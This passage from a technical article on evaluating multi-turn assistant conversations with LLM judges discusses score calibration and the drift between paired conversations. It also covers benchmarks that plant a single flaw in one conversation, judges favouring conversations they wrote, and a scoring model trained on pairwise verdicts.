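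Comparable scores can still be inaccurate. The formula preserves the order in which a judge ranks conversations, including any mistakes in that order. Even random scores would end up with the right mean and spread. On the same phone calls, people agreed 84.2% of the time about which of two agents had handled the task better. Choosing the shorter call was right 65.0% of the time, and no judge did better.

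Calibration is most useful when different papers use different judges and report their scores on the same benchmark. It adds nothing when one judge scores both models, because it shifts and rescales both models' scores in the same way. It also can't correct a judge that favours one model.

### Two conversations from one scenario drift apart

Suppose two assistants receive the same opening message about planning a house move. One asks for the date, and the simulated user gives it. The other starts with a packing list, and the simulated user asks where to buy boxes. By the fifth turn, the first conversation is about hiring a van for a particular Saturday and the second is about fragile dishes.

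A judge can still decide which user got more help, but the answers it compares no longer respond to the same question, and one user may have made harder requests than the other. The result then depends less on the shared scenario and more on chance variation in each conversation. Averaging over several conversations per scenario helps with this, but repeating the judgment does not.

One remedy is to fix the user's messages in advance, as MT-Bench does. This keeps each pair of conversations on the same topic, but the messages may not suit both assistants. In an example from the human-labelled dataset of Tang, Feng and colleagues, a user asks for travel inspiration. One assistant suggests Machu Picchu in Peru, and the other suggests Japan, Iceland and the Amalfi Coast in Italy. The next message in both conversations is "Can you tell me more about Machu Picchu?", which makes no sense after the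 second assistant's reply. Any later difference in quality may partly reflect which assistant the scripted messages fit.

A shared opening, like the fixed histories in *MultiChallenge*, avoids this mismatch but tests only how each assistant continues a conversation. As a compromise, each assistant can continue for two or three turns with a simulated user, who can respond to what the assistant says while the conversations have less time to diverge.

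Neither design suits a scenario in which the assistant's first reply determines whether the user gets help, because the divergence is part of what the evaluation should measure. Full conversations with several runs per scenario work better here, even if the individual pairs are harder to compare.

### Planting one flaw

Evaluators can test a judge by creating pairs in which one conversation is known to be worse. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and company financial reports. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn, such as the assistant contradicting an earlier answer, inventing a fact that isn't in the source document or forgetting an instruction.

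The researchers generated the two conversations separately, from the same document and with the same type of user. If they had copied a good conversation and edited one turn, a judge could have found the flaw by looking for the only passage that differed, without assessing either conversation. Both conversations also contain a situation in which the flaw could occur. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the good conversation also asks something that the document can't answer, and the assistant says so.

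Tang, Liu and colleagues give a judge credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw, so a judge can rarely get credit by guessing. After automatic checks and other filters, 652 of 1,200 generated pairs of conversations remained. The researchers had 21 models judge these pairs and ranked the judges with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each correct judgment as a win for the judge and each mistake as a win for the pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the 21 judges.

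Which model writes the conversations affects how the judges rank. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979. So although a planted flaw gives a known answer, it does not remove a model's advantage in judging conversations it wrote.

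For 100 of the pairs, the study also had each judge score the two conversations separately from 1 to 10, and the conversation with the higher score counted as the winner. The resulting ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.809 with the ranking from direct comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones on average, while the gap was below 1 point for the three weakest judges. A strong judge can evidently notice one flawed turn without a second conversation for comparison. Tang, Liu and colleagues still consider direct comparison better for telling judges apart, but a correlation between rankings does not show which format finds more flaws.

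Pairs with planted flaws are simpler than the ones in a normal evaluation. Two real assistants can each make several kinds of mistakes, so the judge has to decide, for example, whether a forgotten instruction is worse than an evasive answer. A judge that scores well on planted flaws can find a problem, but it may not weigh several problems as people do.

### Learning a score from pairwise verdicts

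Pairwise verdicts can also serve as training data for a model that scores one conversation at a time. Tang, Feng and colleagues trained such a model, MTDEval, on about 11,000 pairs of dialogues with two to ten turns. Five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had judged each pair. MTDEval gives each dialogue a quality score $q$ and treats the chance that dialogue B is better as

$$P(B \text{ is better}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_B - q_A}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

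where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in one dialogue's quality. This is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, but the strength belongs to a dialogue and the trained model can calculate it for a dialogue it has never seen. Training also estimates how often each of the five judges is right, so that more reliable judges have more influence.

Because MTDEval scores each dialogue separately, the order of a pair can't affect the result. It also calculates the score directly instead of generating text, so there is no random choice of words. On MT-Bench pairs with human votes, excluding ties, it matched the human preference 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for GPT-4o. It was less successful at reproducing absolute ratings on MT-Bench, where its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o.

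The training data favour clear cases. The researchers chose answers with noticeable differences in quality and kept only pairs on which all five judges gave consistent verdicts after the two dialogues were swapped. This removed many verdicts that depended on position, but it probably also removed many of the close pairs that are most important to resolve for a leaderboard.

MTDEval can also learn the judges' shared mistakes. Its training method assumes that, once the better dialogue is known, the five judges make their errors independently. The studies of judge panels found substantial correlations between errors, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than the method assumes. If all five prefer a certain style, MTDEval will learn to reward it, and repeated runs won't reveal the problem because its scores don't vary between them.
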